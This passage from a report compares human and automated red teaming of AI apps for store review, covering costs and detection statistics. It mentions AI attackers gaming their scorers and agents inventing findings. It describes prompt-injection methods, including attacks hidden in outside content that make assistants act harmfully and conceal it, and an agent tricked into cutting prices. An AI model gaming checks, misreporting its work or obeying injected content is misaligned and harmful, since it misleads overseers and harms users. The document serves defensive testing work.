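Much of this difference probably comes from the length of the conversations. The automated attacks used a single turn, whereas about 92% of successful human attacks took more than one. Li and colleagues left out a known multi-turn automated attack because its code was not available, and they advise caution in comparing the human and automated results. Their experiment shows that long conversations could defeat these defences, but it did not test whether software could conduct such conversations as well as people.

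The defences also ranked differently against people than against automated attacks. One defence had resisted every automated attack in its developers' own tests, but people defeated it on 70% of requests. They had less success against a defence that had done worse against automated attacks. A store that tested apps only with automated attacks could therefore misjudge which apps would withstand human attackers.

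The testers' expertise also mattered. In a separate test on biology, the testers, who lacked technical training, struggled to succeed within 30 minutes. The researchers removed the time limit and ended the test after a total of 240 hours of work. People still beat the combined automated attacks by about 26 percentage points, but they succeeded less often than on the general requests.

### Crowds competing for prizes

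In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations compared people with an automated search program on the same 29 scenarios, in which an assistant had some protection against prompt injection. People got past the protection in all 29 scenarios, and the program did so in 20 (69%).

The human red teaming was a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. A scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, a rule that strongly favours a large group. If each of 500 people independently had a 1% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. Most individual submissions failed. Against one defence, between 0 and 2.4% succeeded, depending on the model.

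A store that gives one tester twelve hours per app shouldn't expect to match the crowd's perfect score. Nasr and colleagues warn that participants' skills varied widely and that the cost of an attempt is very different for a person and a program. But the crowd needed fewer attempts overall than the search program, so its success did not come from volume alone.

Two larger competitions did not include automated red teaming, but they show which kinds of attack work for people. The security company Gray Swan AI ran both with support from government institutes and AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated settings, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Attacks hidden in outside content, such as a web page or document, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared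 with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. A store tester who only chats with an app would miss the more effective method.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the later competition, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded in 8,648. In most scenarios, participants had to make an assistant do something harmful and hide it from the user. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. Even the most resistant model failed in 13 of 37 scenarios.

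A few skilled participants disproportionately influenced these results. The rules also helped attackers, who could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, while a real outsider would have to guess both.

Some participants may also have had help from AI, so "human" results from open competitions may include some automated work. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), which concerns conventional hacking contests, argues that organisers of online events have little chance of detecting such help. The organisers of one event banned about a hundred teams after it ended.

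### AI agents as red teamers

By 2026 AI agents were outperforming people in at least one large test. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI trained to attack other models while those models learned to resist. The researchers tested it on a copy of the scenarios from Gray Swan's later competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026).

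GPT-5.5, an ordinary OpenAI model with no special training, did about as well as human testers without testing its attacks on the target first. It did much better when it could try an attack, see the response and revise. Adapting this way was one of the main advantages human testers had over the automated attacks of 2024.

The size of GPT-Red's lead is less certain. Its training used as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, and it had probably practised on GPT-5.1, since the training included earlier OpenAI models. The human participants divided their time among many models whose names they couldn't see.

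The scoring is also unclear. OpenAI describes the two figures as shares of scenarios, whereas Wallace and colleagues describe them as average attack success rates. If the 13% is an average over individual attacks, it understates what the whole crowd achieved. The 29-scenario study counted a human success whenever anyone succeeded, and that rule could have produced a much higher figure from the same attempts.

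Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't universally better than people, who may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not consider. In these tests the researchers gave GPT-Red a goal and a place to put the attack, whereas a store reviewer has to work out both from an unfamiliar app.

However, GPT-Red can attack a complete application. Andon Labs, an outside company, built an AI agent to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red attacked the agent and achieved all three of OpenAI's goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent misuse, so other app store operators would need to train their own system or use a general model. The announcement doesn't mention using GPT-Red to review plugins for OpenAI's directory.

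Training against automated attacks can also protect models from human attackers. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained a small OpenAI model this way, and its resistance to human attackers who adapted their approach rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. This suggests that people and software exploit many of the same weaknesses, though human attacks still succeeded almost 12% of the time.

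Automated testers also differ from one another. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 attacks by AI models on the same insecure server. One model fully broke in on 85% of its runs but never tried reusing passwords between services. Another succeeded on 56% but took 98 different routes in 100 runs. The target was conventional software, but a store testing AI apps would face a similar choice between a tool that reliably confirms familiar flaws and one that explores more widely.

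AI agents also do well in conventional hacking contests with known answers. Veas Chavez, del Mundo de Torres and Turiel (*Cybersecurity AI*, 2025) report that their agent found 41 of 45 hidden answers in one contest. They consider such contests solved for well-designed agents, but think contests that combine attack and defence still test abilities unique to people.

### The cost of a successful attack

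*Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, gives unusually complete figures for human testing. Seven experts spent 144 hours attacking a simulated banking assistant, at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attacks, and 386 succeeded against at least one model. On average, the testing cost about $139 an hour and $52 per successful attack, and the experts succeeded about once every 22 minutes of testing time.

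However, many of the experts' 386 successful attacks probably exploited the same weakness, and a single repair might have stopped dozens of them. The experts' work covered 42 pairs, apparently combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, at about $476 per pair. A store that paid testers for each success could end up paying for many versions of one finding.

Public competitions look much cheaper. Prize money came to less than $3 per successful attack in the 2025 competition and less than $5 in the later one, but those figures exclude staff, computing and the unpaid time of entrants who won nothing. OpenAI gives no cost per finding for GPT-Red.

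### Deciding what counts as a success

Automated red teaming also needs a reliable way to score results. Nasr and colleagues found that an automated attacker sometimes raised its score without achieving the real goal, by exploiting a weakness in the scoring. They checked successful attacks by hand to rule this out. Automatic checks also made mistakes in their competition for human attackers, so human judges settled appeals.

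Dziemian and colleagues used ordinary code to check whether the assistant had taken the harmful action. An LLM judge then scored how well the attack was hidden, on a scale from 0 to 10. They based the pass mark of 7 on earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. A different mark would have changed the number of successes, but probably not which assistants had taken a harmful action.

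Some evidence suggests that LLM judges and people agree. *FERRET* (2026), a study of an automated red teaming tool, had people label 1,000 examples. They found a success rate of 27.4%, in line with the automated results. But the judge and the people could have flagged similar shares of conversations without flagging the same ones.

Judges agree less often when the question is ambiguous. Mulla and colleagues used two LLM judges to identify automated sessions, and one found 580 while the other found 881. In the earlier test of 782 GPTs, even the human labellers barely agreed about disguised requests.

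None of these studies measured how well a judge handles a type of policy it was not set up for. A store that added a rule, such as a ban on unlicensed financial advice, would need people to label new examples before it could trust the judge's verdicts.

Ordinary code can detect some failures without a judge. Guo and colleagues trained their model only on tasks that code could grade, because training against an LLM judge can teach a model to exploit the judge's mistakes. Code can also use the planted strings in the notes assistant's account to check for failures.

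### NIST's tests of whole applications

NIST compared three ways of testing complete applications in the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. The chatbots had to discuss television without spoilers, plan meals or plan trips. These harmless tasks stood in for riskier ones, so revealing a plot twist represented leaking private information.

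NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) combines model testing, red teaming and field testing. Model testing confirms what an application can do. For this, NIST used only three to eight fixed prompts per job. Red teamers stressed the chatbots by trying to make them break their rules, and field testers used them as ordinary customers, to show normal use.

The public could volunteer as red teamers, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), so their skills probably varied. Annotators labelled the conversations from all three kinds of test, and the human testers answered questionnaires. NIST (2025) combined the results into risk scores and published three examples:

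| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

*Scores out of 10 from NIST. Higher scores mean more risk. Scores for different applications are not comparable.*

Each method produced the worst score for a different application. The trip planner did almost perfectly on five fixed prompts but did worse when red teamers tried to make it give false travel information. Eight fixed prompts revealed more risk in the meal planner than either group of people did. Several of those prompts were about allergies and other dietary needs, so a short list can work well when its author knows what is likely to go wrong.

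The TV guide did worst in ordinary use, mainly because of users' questionnaire answers. Annotators rated its red teaming conversations slightly riskier, at 3.75 compared with 3.58. Users may have noticed spoilers that annotators missed, or they may have judged the chatbot more harshly.

These scores are weak evidence about automated red teaming, because a few fixed prompts can't represent software that adapts its attacks. They also measure whether the applications gave valid and reliable answers, not whether the applications were secure. They still support including ordinary requests in a red team's plan, as the tester of the notes assistant did.

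Even the human labels were uncertain. Before calibration, annotators gave a definite answer in 630 judgments and found a broken rule in 185 of them (29%). In another 111, they couldn't tell. In the calibrated set, the rate of broken rules was 18% (49 of 267). The two sets may cover different conversations, so calibration may not explain the whole drop.

In a separate exercise linked to ARIA, about 40 AI researchers had two days to attack AI systems and found 139 new ways to break them, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. That is about 1.7 findings per person per day. NIST has not published the report, so outsiders can't tell how serious or distinct the findings were.

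### What explains the conflicting results

| Study | People | Automation | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 52–88% | 8–68% | Any of up to three testers, or any of six programs, obtained a harmful answer |
| Mulla and colleagues | 47.6% | 69.5% | A player eventually solved the puzzle |
| Nasr and colleagues | 100% | 69% | Any participant, or the search program, broke the scenario |
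| Wallace and colleagues | 13% | 84% | An attack worked; unclear whether the human figure pools participants |

*Direct comparisons of human and automated attacks. The rows use different targets and scoring.*

How successes are counted can, by itself, greatly change the reported success rate. On Crucible, the same events gave a success rate of about 2% per attempt and 49% per player-puzzle pair. In Gray Swan's later competition, the 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the attacks that participants submitted for judging. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates can count as measurements of safety. At a minimum, a store comparing two testing services would need to give both the same apps, goals and definition of success.

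Success rates also depend heavily on the target model. In the same competition, the success rate was 17 times as high against the weakest model as against the strongest. GPT-Red itself succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6, a newer model trained to resist it. A low success rate may therefore reflect a strong model rather than a weak tester.

Time and skill explain much of the human advantage in the older studies. Li and colleagues gave experts up to 30 minutes per conversation but gave the programs only one turn, and Nasr and colleagues pooled the efforts of hundreds of people. Automation also seems to have improved since then. AI agents can now revise an attack after seeing the response, so results from 2024 are a poor guide to what automation can do today.

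Some differences come from the method. Software can repeat an attack thousands of times, which helps most when the goal is clear and a program can recognise success. People should have an advantage when nobody has defined the goal, but these comparisons hardly tested that because the organisers chose the goals beforehand. NIST came closer to testing it by asking its red teamers whether they had produced any harm outside the assigned scenario.

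A fairer experiment for stores would use real third-party apps, some with flaws planted by the researchers. Human testers and AI agents would receive only the listing and a test account, with equal budgets and no list of goals. Judges who didn't know which group reported a finding would then count the distinct flaws, including any the researchers hadn't planted.

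## Coverage and cost compared across the cases

None of those experiments gave testers a random selection of apps from a real store, so they can't tell an operator how many people to hire. An operator can still work out how likely a test is to find a flaw, and what the test would cost. The stores start from very different positions:

| Store | Who tests before listing | Do people attack the app? | What brings in a person | After a change | Who pays |
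|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa and Google Assistant, 2019–20 | Probably people and software | No sign of it | Not disclosed | Server code could change without review | Not disclosed |
| GPT Store | Software and people | Not disclosed | User reports and appeals; otherwise not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| ChatGPT directory | Software and a review team | Not disclosed | Submissions, appeals and user reports; depth not disclosed | Daily scan of tool definitions; new review for skills | No fee mentioned |
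| Claude directory | Software; people for Verified connectors | Only a functional test documented | Mainly usefulness, as judged by software | Connector tools can change without resubmission; plugins get a new scan | Anthropic; listing is free |
| Microsoft 365 Certification (optional) | Analysts and penetration testers | Yes, mainly the conventional software | Developer applies | Yearly recertification | Microsoft for up to 12 days, or the developer |
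| Salesforce AgentExchange | Developer's scanners, then Salesforce's security team | Yes; attacks on the model not disclosed | Every submission of most kinds | Short declaration; usually a yearly review | $999 per attempt for paid apps |
| Apple App Store | Software, then people | Some search for hidden features | Submission of an app or update | Updates need review; server changes don't | Apple employs the reviewers |
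| Google Play | Software and people | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Rechecks after publication | Not disclosed |
| ClawHub | Software | None documented | Severe findings, reports and appeals | New scan of each version; daily rescans | Not disclosed |

*Practices the operators document, except for the voice assistants, where outside researchers inferred them.*

Most operators explain what developers must submit in much more detail than what reviewers do with it. Only Microsoft's certification and Salesforce's review clearly involve attacks by people.

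### What a clean test shows

If an app fails each test independently with probability *p*, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a tester who runs *n* tests has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of seeing at least one failure.

| Independent tests | Chance of seeing a failure that occurs 1% of the time | Highest plausible failure rate if every test is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 31% |
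| 30 | 26% | 10% |
| 120 | 70% | 2.5% |
| 299 | 95% | 1% |

OpenAI asks plugin developers for eight test cases, and the tester of the hypothetical notes assistant made 120 runs. Neither is enough to rule out a failure that occurs once in a hundred runs.

The last column estimates how high an app's failure rate could be if it passed every test. This is usually taken to be the rate *p* at which *n* clean results in a row would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

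Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended that surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication use it for samples of more than 30. Eight tests are too few for the rule, which would give 37.5%, so the table uses the exact figure.

After 120 clean runs, the notes assistant could still fail up to 2.5% of the time. If 5,000 users each made one request a day, there could be up to 125 failures a day, assuming their requests resembled the tests.

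An operator usually knows something about an app before testing it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* for including such knowledge in the calculation. If experience with similar apps were worth another 100 clean tests, the notes assistant's 120 runs would count as 220, and the limit would fall to about 1.4%. They also warn that using upper limits to be cautious can backfire in later decisions. For example, an operator that ranked apps by their upper limits would keep sending testers to the least-tested apps, including harmless ones.

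### Where the formula breaks down

The 120 runs were 40 different tests, each repeated three times. Whether the repeats help depends on what a 1% failure rate means. If the app fails at random on 1% of runs, regardless of the request, all 120 runs count and the chance of seeing a failure is 70%. If it always fails on 1% of possible requests and never on the rest, the repeats add nothing. With only 40 independent tests, the chance of seeing a failure is 33%, and if all 40 pass, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 7.5%.

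Real apps fall in between. In the experiment where small models received each harmful request 20 times, about three-quarters of the requests got the same label every time. This suggests that a tester with a fixed number of runs should usually use more of them on new requests than on repeats, except where an answer was borderline.

*GreyZone* (2026) describes a test of four automated red-teaming services on 46 scenarios in ten agent applications, with three runs of each scenario. If a service could exploit a weakness one time in five, three runs would reveal it only 49% of the time. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of attacking model and target. That is reasonable for measuring how consistently an attacker succeeds, but 30 runs have about a three-in-four chance of missing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs.

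A skilled tester can improve on these odds by choosing tests deliberately. In the 2025 competition to attack AI agents, attacks hidden in outside content succeeded almost five times as often as attacks typed into the chat. If the average success rates applied to one app, and attempts were independent, a tester would need ten hidden attacks for a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with 52 typed ones. Testers can also learn during testing, as the notes assistant's tester did by working out the cause of an intermittent leak.

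However, an expert's results don't translate into a failure rate for ordinary users, so the rule of three can't be applied to everyday use. An expert who fails 120 times has shown that the app resists that expert's attacks, which may be more useful to a store than the results of 120 random requests.

No amount of testing helps if a developer hides the bad behaviour from reviewers. If an app behaves well whenever a reviewer uses it, *p* is zero in the review, so the formula gives a zero chance of detection for any *n*. The same is true if the developer adds the bad behaviour after approval.

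Sampling limits audits too. For Microsoft's certification, analysts examine a sample of a developer's servers and other components. They sample one if there are five or fewer, and four if there are more than 30. If four of a company's 40 servers have a weakness, a random sample of four would include at least one of them only 36% of the time. The analysts may do better because they choose the sample to cover different systems and locations, and can enlarge it if they find discrepancies.

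### China's manual test quota

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires at least 90% of a model's answers in manual testing to be free of 31 listed risks, which range from incitement to subvert the state to invasion of privacy.

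An appendix of reference methods explains how to check this. The assessor builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, picks at least 1,000 at random and checks the model's answers manually. A separate test of at least 1,000 questions uses keywords or classifiers, with the same 90% pass mark. People also test at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

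The manual part comes to 1,600 questions, which at a minute each would take about 27 hours, more than twice the time spent on the notes assistant. The questions come from a prepared bank and nobody has to adapt them to the model's answers, so this isn't manual red teaming in the usual sense. They also test what a model says rather than what an app does with its tools.

The sample is large enough to measure an overall rate well. If a model truly gave safe answers 90% of the time, the measured rate would usually be within about two percentage points of that. The pass mark is weaker, because a model can give 100 unsafe answers out of 1,000 and still pass, and the score combines very different risks. The question bank needs only 20 questions on privacy, so a random half of a 2,000-question bank might include ten of them. A model could fail all ten and still score 99%. A hard gate, like the one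 for the notes assistant's emails, prevents this.

The standard applies to organisations and individuals that provide generative AI services to the public. It doesn't require stores to test the apps they list. If a store adopted the quota of 1,000 manual questions per app, testing 100,000 apps would take about 1.7 million hours at a minute per question.

### What human testing would cost

The basic cost is the number of apps multiplied by the hours per round of testing, the hourly rate and the number of rounds. The twelve hours for the notes assistant already include one retest after a fix.

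Hourly rates vary by less than a factor of two. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) puts the average US penetration tester's salary at $125,034 a year. Allowing for holidays, training and meetings, a tester might spend 1,600 hours a year on tests, which makes the salary about $78 per testing hour before the employer's other costs. OpenAI paid most of its GPT-4 red teamers about $100 an hour, and the experts who attacked a simulated banking assistant cost about $139. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) assumes $150 for a junior penetration tester. At these rates, twelve hours would cost between $940 and $1,800.

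| What people would test | Hours | Working years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT directory: 856 outside apps | 10,272 | 6 | $1.0 million |
| ClawHub: 65,175 skills | 782,100 | 489 | $78 million |
| GPT Store: 3 million custom chatbots | 36 million | 22,500 | $3.6 billion |
| Apple: 9.1 million submissions in 2025 | 109 million | 68,000 | $10.9 billion |

*Illustrative: twelve hours each, $100 an hour and 1,600 hours a year.*

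OpenAI could easily afford the first of these, but 22,500 testers for the GPT Store would be hard to justify, since most of its chatbots differed little from the model underneath. Between these extremes, the result depends mainly on the hours spent on each app. Spending one hour on each ClawHub skill would cost about $6.5 million instead of $78 million, but it would leave no time for long conversations or repeated runs.

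Retests add less to the store's workload than to the developer's wait. In the invented example, the first round takes ten hours and each retest two, so an app that failed four times would take 18 hours in all. In the OpenAI forum thread *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, one developer reported a fourth rejection, after waiting one to two weeks each time, and complained of having to guess which tool label the reviewer thought was wrong. Naming the label would have taken the reviewer a few seconds and might have saved both sides another round.

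Specialist audits cost more per app. At $150 an hour, the 12 days of penetration testing that Microsoft may pay for would cost $14,400. Testing all 856 apps at that price would cost about $12 million.

### What automated testing would cost

*AMT-X* (2026) reports that an automated attack costs about $0.067, mostly for running the models under attack. Scoring costs extra, and *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) reports a cost of about $0.014 per conversation turn for an LLM judge. If each attack takes three turns, 120 attacks on one app would cost about $8 to run and $5 to judge. At $13 per app, a store could test all 856 third-party apps in the ChatGPT directory for about $11,000, or three million apps for $39 million.

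Judging can cost more than attacking. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes a system that used three judges for every response, and they accounted for 54 to 72% of its spending. Developing the attacks cost about $116, and testing each additional model then cost $1 to $3. A store could spread the development cost over thousands of apps, but it would have to keep paying to update the attacks.

AI agents that explore a target on their own cost more. In the comparison with cybersecurity professionals, one version of an agent cost $18.21 an hour and another cost $59, but they found similar numbers of vulnerabilities. These agents tested a computer network rather than apps built on language models, and they couldn't operate graphical interfaces, which would be a problem when testing apps that embed web pages.

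False findings also cost money. In the Active Directory study, where AI agents attacked a practice network, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $3.63 per confirmed finding when software guided its work and $8.26 when it worked alone. The researchers attribute part of the difference to findings the model invented. They estimate that a person would have cost 10 to 21 times as much as the guided agent, but they caution that the network was built to be vulnerable and that human testers also provide judgement and advice on fixes.

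A more expensive scanner isn't reliably more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared twelve ways of scanning skills with a language model and found that those that used more text or took longer were, if anything, slightly less accurate. One used up to 306,200 tokens (pieces of words) per skill, while another used 8,200 to 11,300. Yet in *SkillMutator* (2026), an inexpensive OpenAI model caught 23.7% of 76 attacks, a better one caught 79.0%, and the most expensive of the three caught 86.8%. These results are compatible because a stronger model can help a scanner even if making the same model read more, or read again, may not.

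These prices don't include the cost of the people who set up test accounts, write the policies for judges and investigate what the software flags. Investigation is usually the largest of these costs, and its size depends on how often the software is wrong.

### Triage with imperfect scanners

As an illustration, suppose a store has 100,000 apps, of which 1% are bad, and a scanner catches 90% of the bad apps and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

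The scanner catches 900 of the 1,000 bad apps and misses 100. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 harmless apps, which is 4,950. That leaves 5,850 apps for people to check. At one hour each, the work falls from 100,000 hours to 5,850, or from about 62 testers working for a year to fewer than four.

Only 15% of the flagged apps are bad, even though the scanner classifies most bad apps and most harmless apps correctly. Harmless apps are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. This is easy to miss in published results. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) reports that its scanner caught 95.05% of bad skills, with a false-positive rate of 7.06% and a precision of 96.95%. Those figures are consistent only if about 70% of the test skills were bad. In the store with 1% bad apps, the same scanner would flag about 7,900 apps, and only 12% of them would be bad.

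The false-positive rate has a very large effect on the human work. *SkillGate* (2026) gives rates of 17.4% and 50.4% for two other scanners. The table changes only that rate and keeps everything else the same:

| Harmless apps wrongly flagged | Apps for people to check | Share of them that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,850 | 15% |
| 17.4% | 18,126 | 5% |
| 50.4% | 50,796 | 2% |

*Illustrative store of 100,000 apps with 1,000 bad ones, 900 of them caught.*

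With the worst of these scanners, reviewers would still have to check half the apps in the store. They would see about 55 harmless apps for each bad one, and might start approving everything out of fatigue.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and their errors add to the scanner's. If reviewers recognise 80% of the bad apps they see, they will stop 720 of the 900 that the scanner flagged, leaving 280 bad apps in the store. The same reviewers checking all 100,000 apps would stop 800. Using the scanner means catching 80 fewer bad apps, but each catch takes about 8 hours of human work instead of 125. Most operators would accept that trade and use some of the time saved to give reviewers more than an hour for the hardest cases.

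The order of the automated stages also matters. *Scan Before You Install* examined two scanners that used simple rules to decide which skills a language model should read. The rules had cleared more than 97% of the bad skills the scanners missed, so those skills never reached the model. Sending everything to a model doesn't reliably solve the problem. *SkillGate* tested one scanner that sent all 1,650 files to a language model and caught only 18% of the malicious ones. SkillGate's own system used the same model with about a third as many calls and caught far more.

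Automated red teaming needs triage too, because its judges raise false alarms. For *PROBE* (2026), two people labelled 208 possible policy violations by AI agents and disagreed about only one. An LLM judge flagged 159 of the other 207. On one critical policy, none of its flags were correct, and on another only 18% were. A store should therefore measure a judge's accuracy separately for each policy before letting it reject an app without human review.

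OpenAI seems to have triaged plugins for its 2023 plugin store. In the forum thread *Has anyone else’s plugin been escalated to OpenAI Trust and Safety team?*, someone apparently on OpenAI's staff replied that automated scoring flagged plugins for manual review. One developer had waited two weeks before the escalation and more than a week after it.

### Ways to allocate testers

At twelve hours per test, one person working 1,600 hours a year can test 133 apps. If they chose apps at random from the illustrative store, they would find one or two bad ones, even if they never missed one.

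**Risk and permissions.** Suppose 10,000 of the apps can both read private data and send it elsewhere, and that half of the 1,000 bad apps are among them. Running the same 133 tests on those apps would find about seven bad ones. Salesforce uses a version of this approach to decide which listed apps to review again. It runs reports on risk factors and considers how long ago it listed the app. An app that has changed significantly is likely to need a new review.

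The weakness here is that developers can label their tools falsely. Anthropic explains that Claude can use a tool's labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, and that tools marked read-only can run without asking. A tool falsely marked read-only could therefore rank as low-risk and also avoid confirmation. A reviewer can check a label in a few minutes by using the tool once and seeing whether anything changed, which is worth doing even for apps that won't get a full test.

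If popular apps are no worse than others, testing the 133 most popular would find no more bad apps than testing 133 at random, but each finding would protect more people. If the popular apps averaged 50,000 users and the high-permission apps 1,000, testing by popularity would protect about ten times as many users as testing by risk. As with the recipe connector and the notes assistant, the better choice depends on how much harm a flaw would do to each user. For a new app, the operator has to guess both the number of users and the harm.

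A store could reject every flagged app automatically and have people review only the appeals. If the developers of half the 4,950 harmless apps appealed, reviewers would have about 2,500 cases, plus any from dishonest developers. That would more than halve the work, but the other 2,475 harmless apps would stay out of the store because their developers gave up or didn't know how to argue. The store would also still carry the 100 bad apps that the scanner missed, so appeals can't be its main defence.

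**Random audits.** The scanner leaves 94,150 apps unflagged, including the 100 bad ones it missed. A tester choosing among them at random would need about 940 tests to find each bad app. Random audits are therefore an inefficient way to clean up a store, but they are much better for checking whether the scanner has stopped working. An audit of 300 unflagged apps would have only a 27% chance of finding at least one of the 100 bad ones. If a new kind of attack had put 2,000 bad apps among the unflagged ones, that chance would be over 99%.

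Operators can combine random audits with the other methods. Xiong and Zhang did something similar when they checked ClawHub's scanners. They grouped flagged skills by which scanners had flagged them, and clean skills by how much access they seemed to need. They then randomly sampled at least one eligible skill from every group and weighted each result by the number of skills it represented. A store could use this method to test a larger share of high-permission apps and still estimate how many bad apps it had missed overall. It would need better records than Xiong and Zhang had, since they could match files exactly for only a tiny share of listings.
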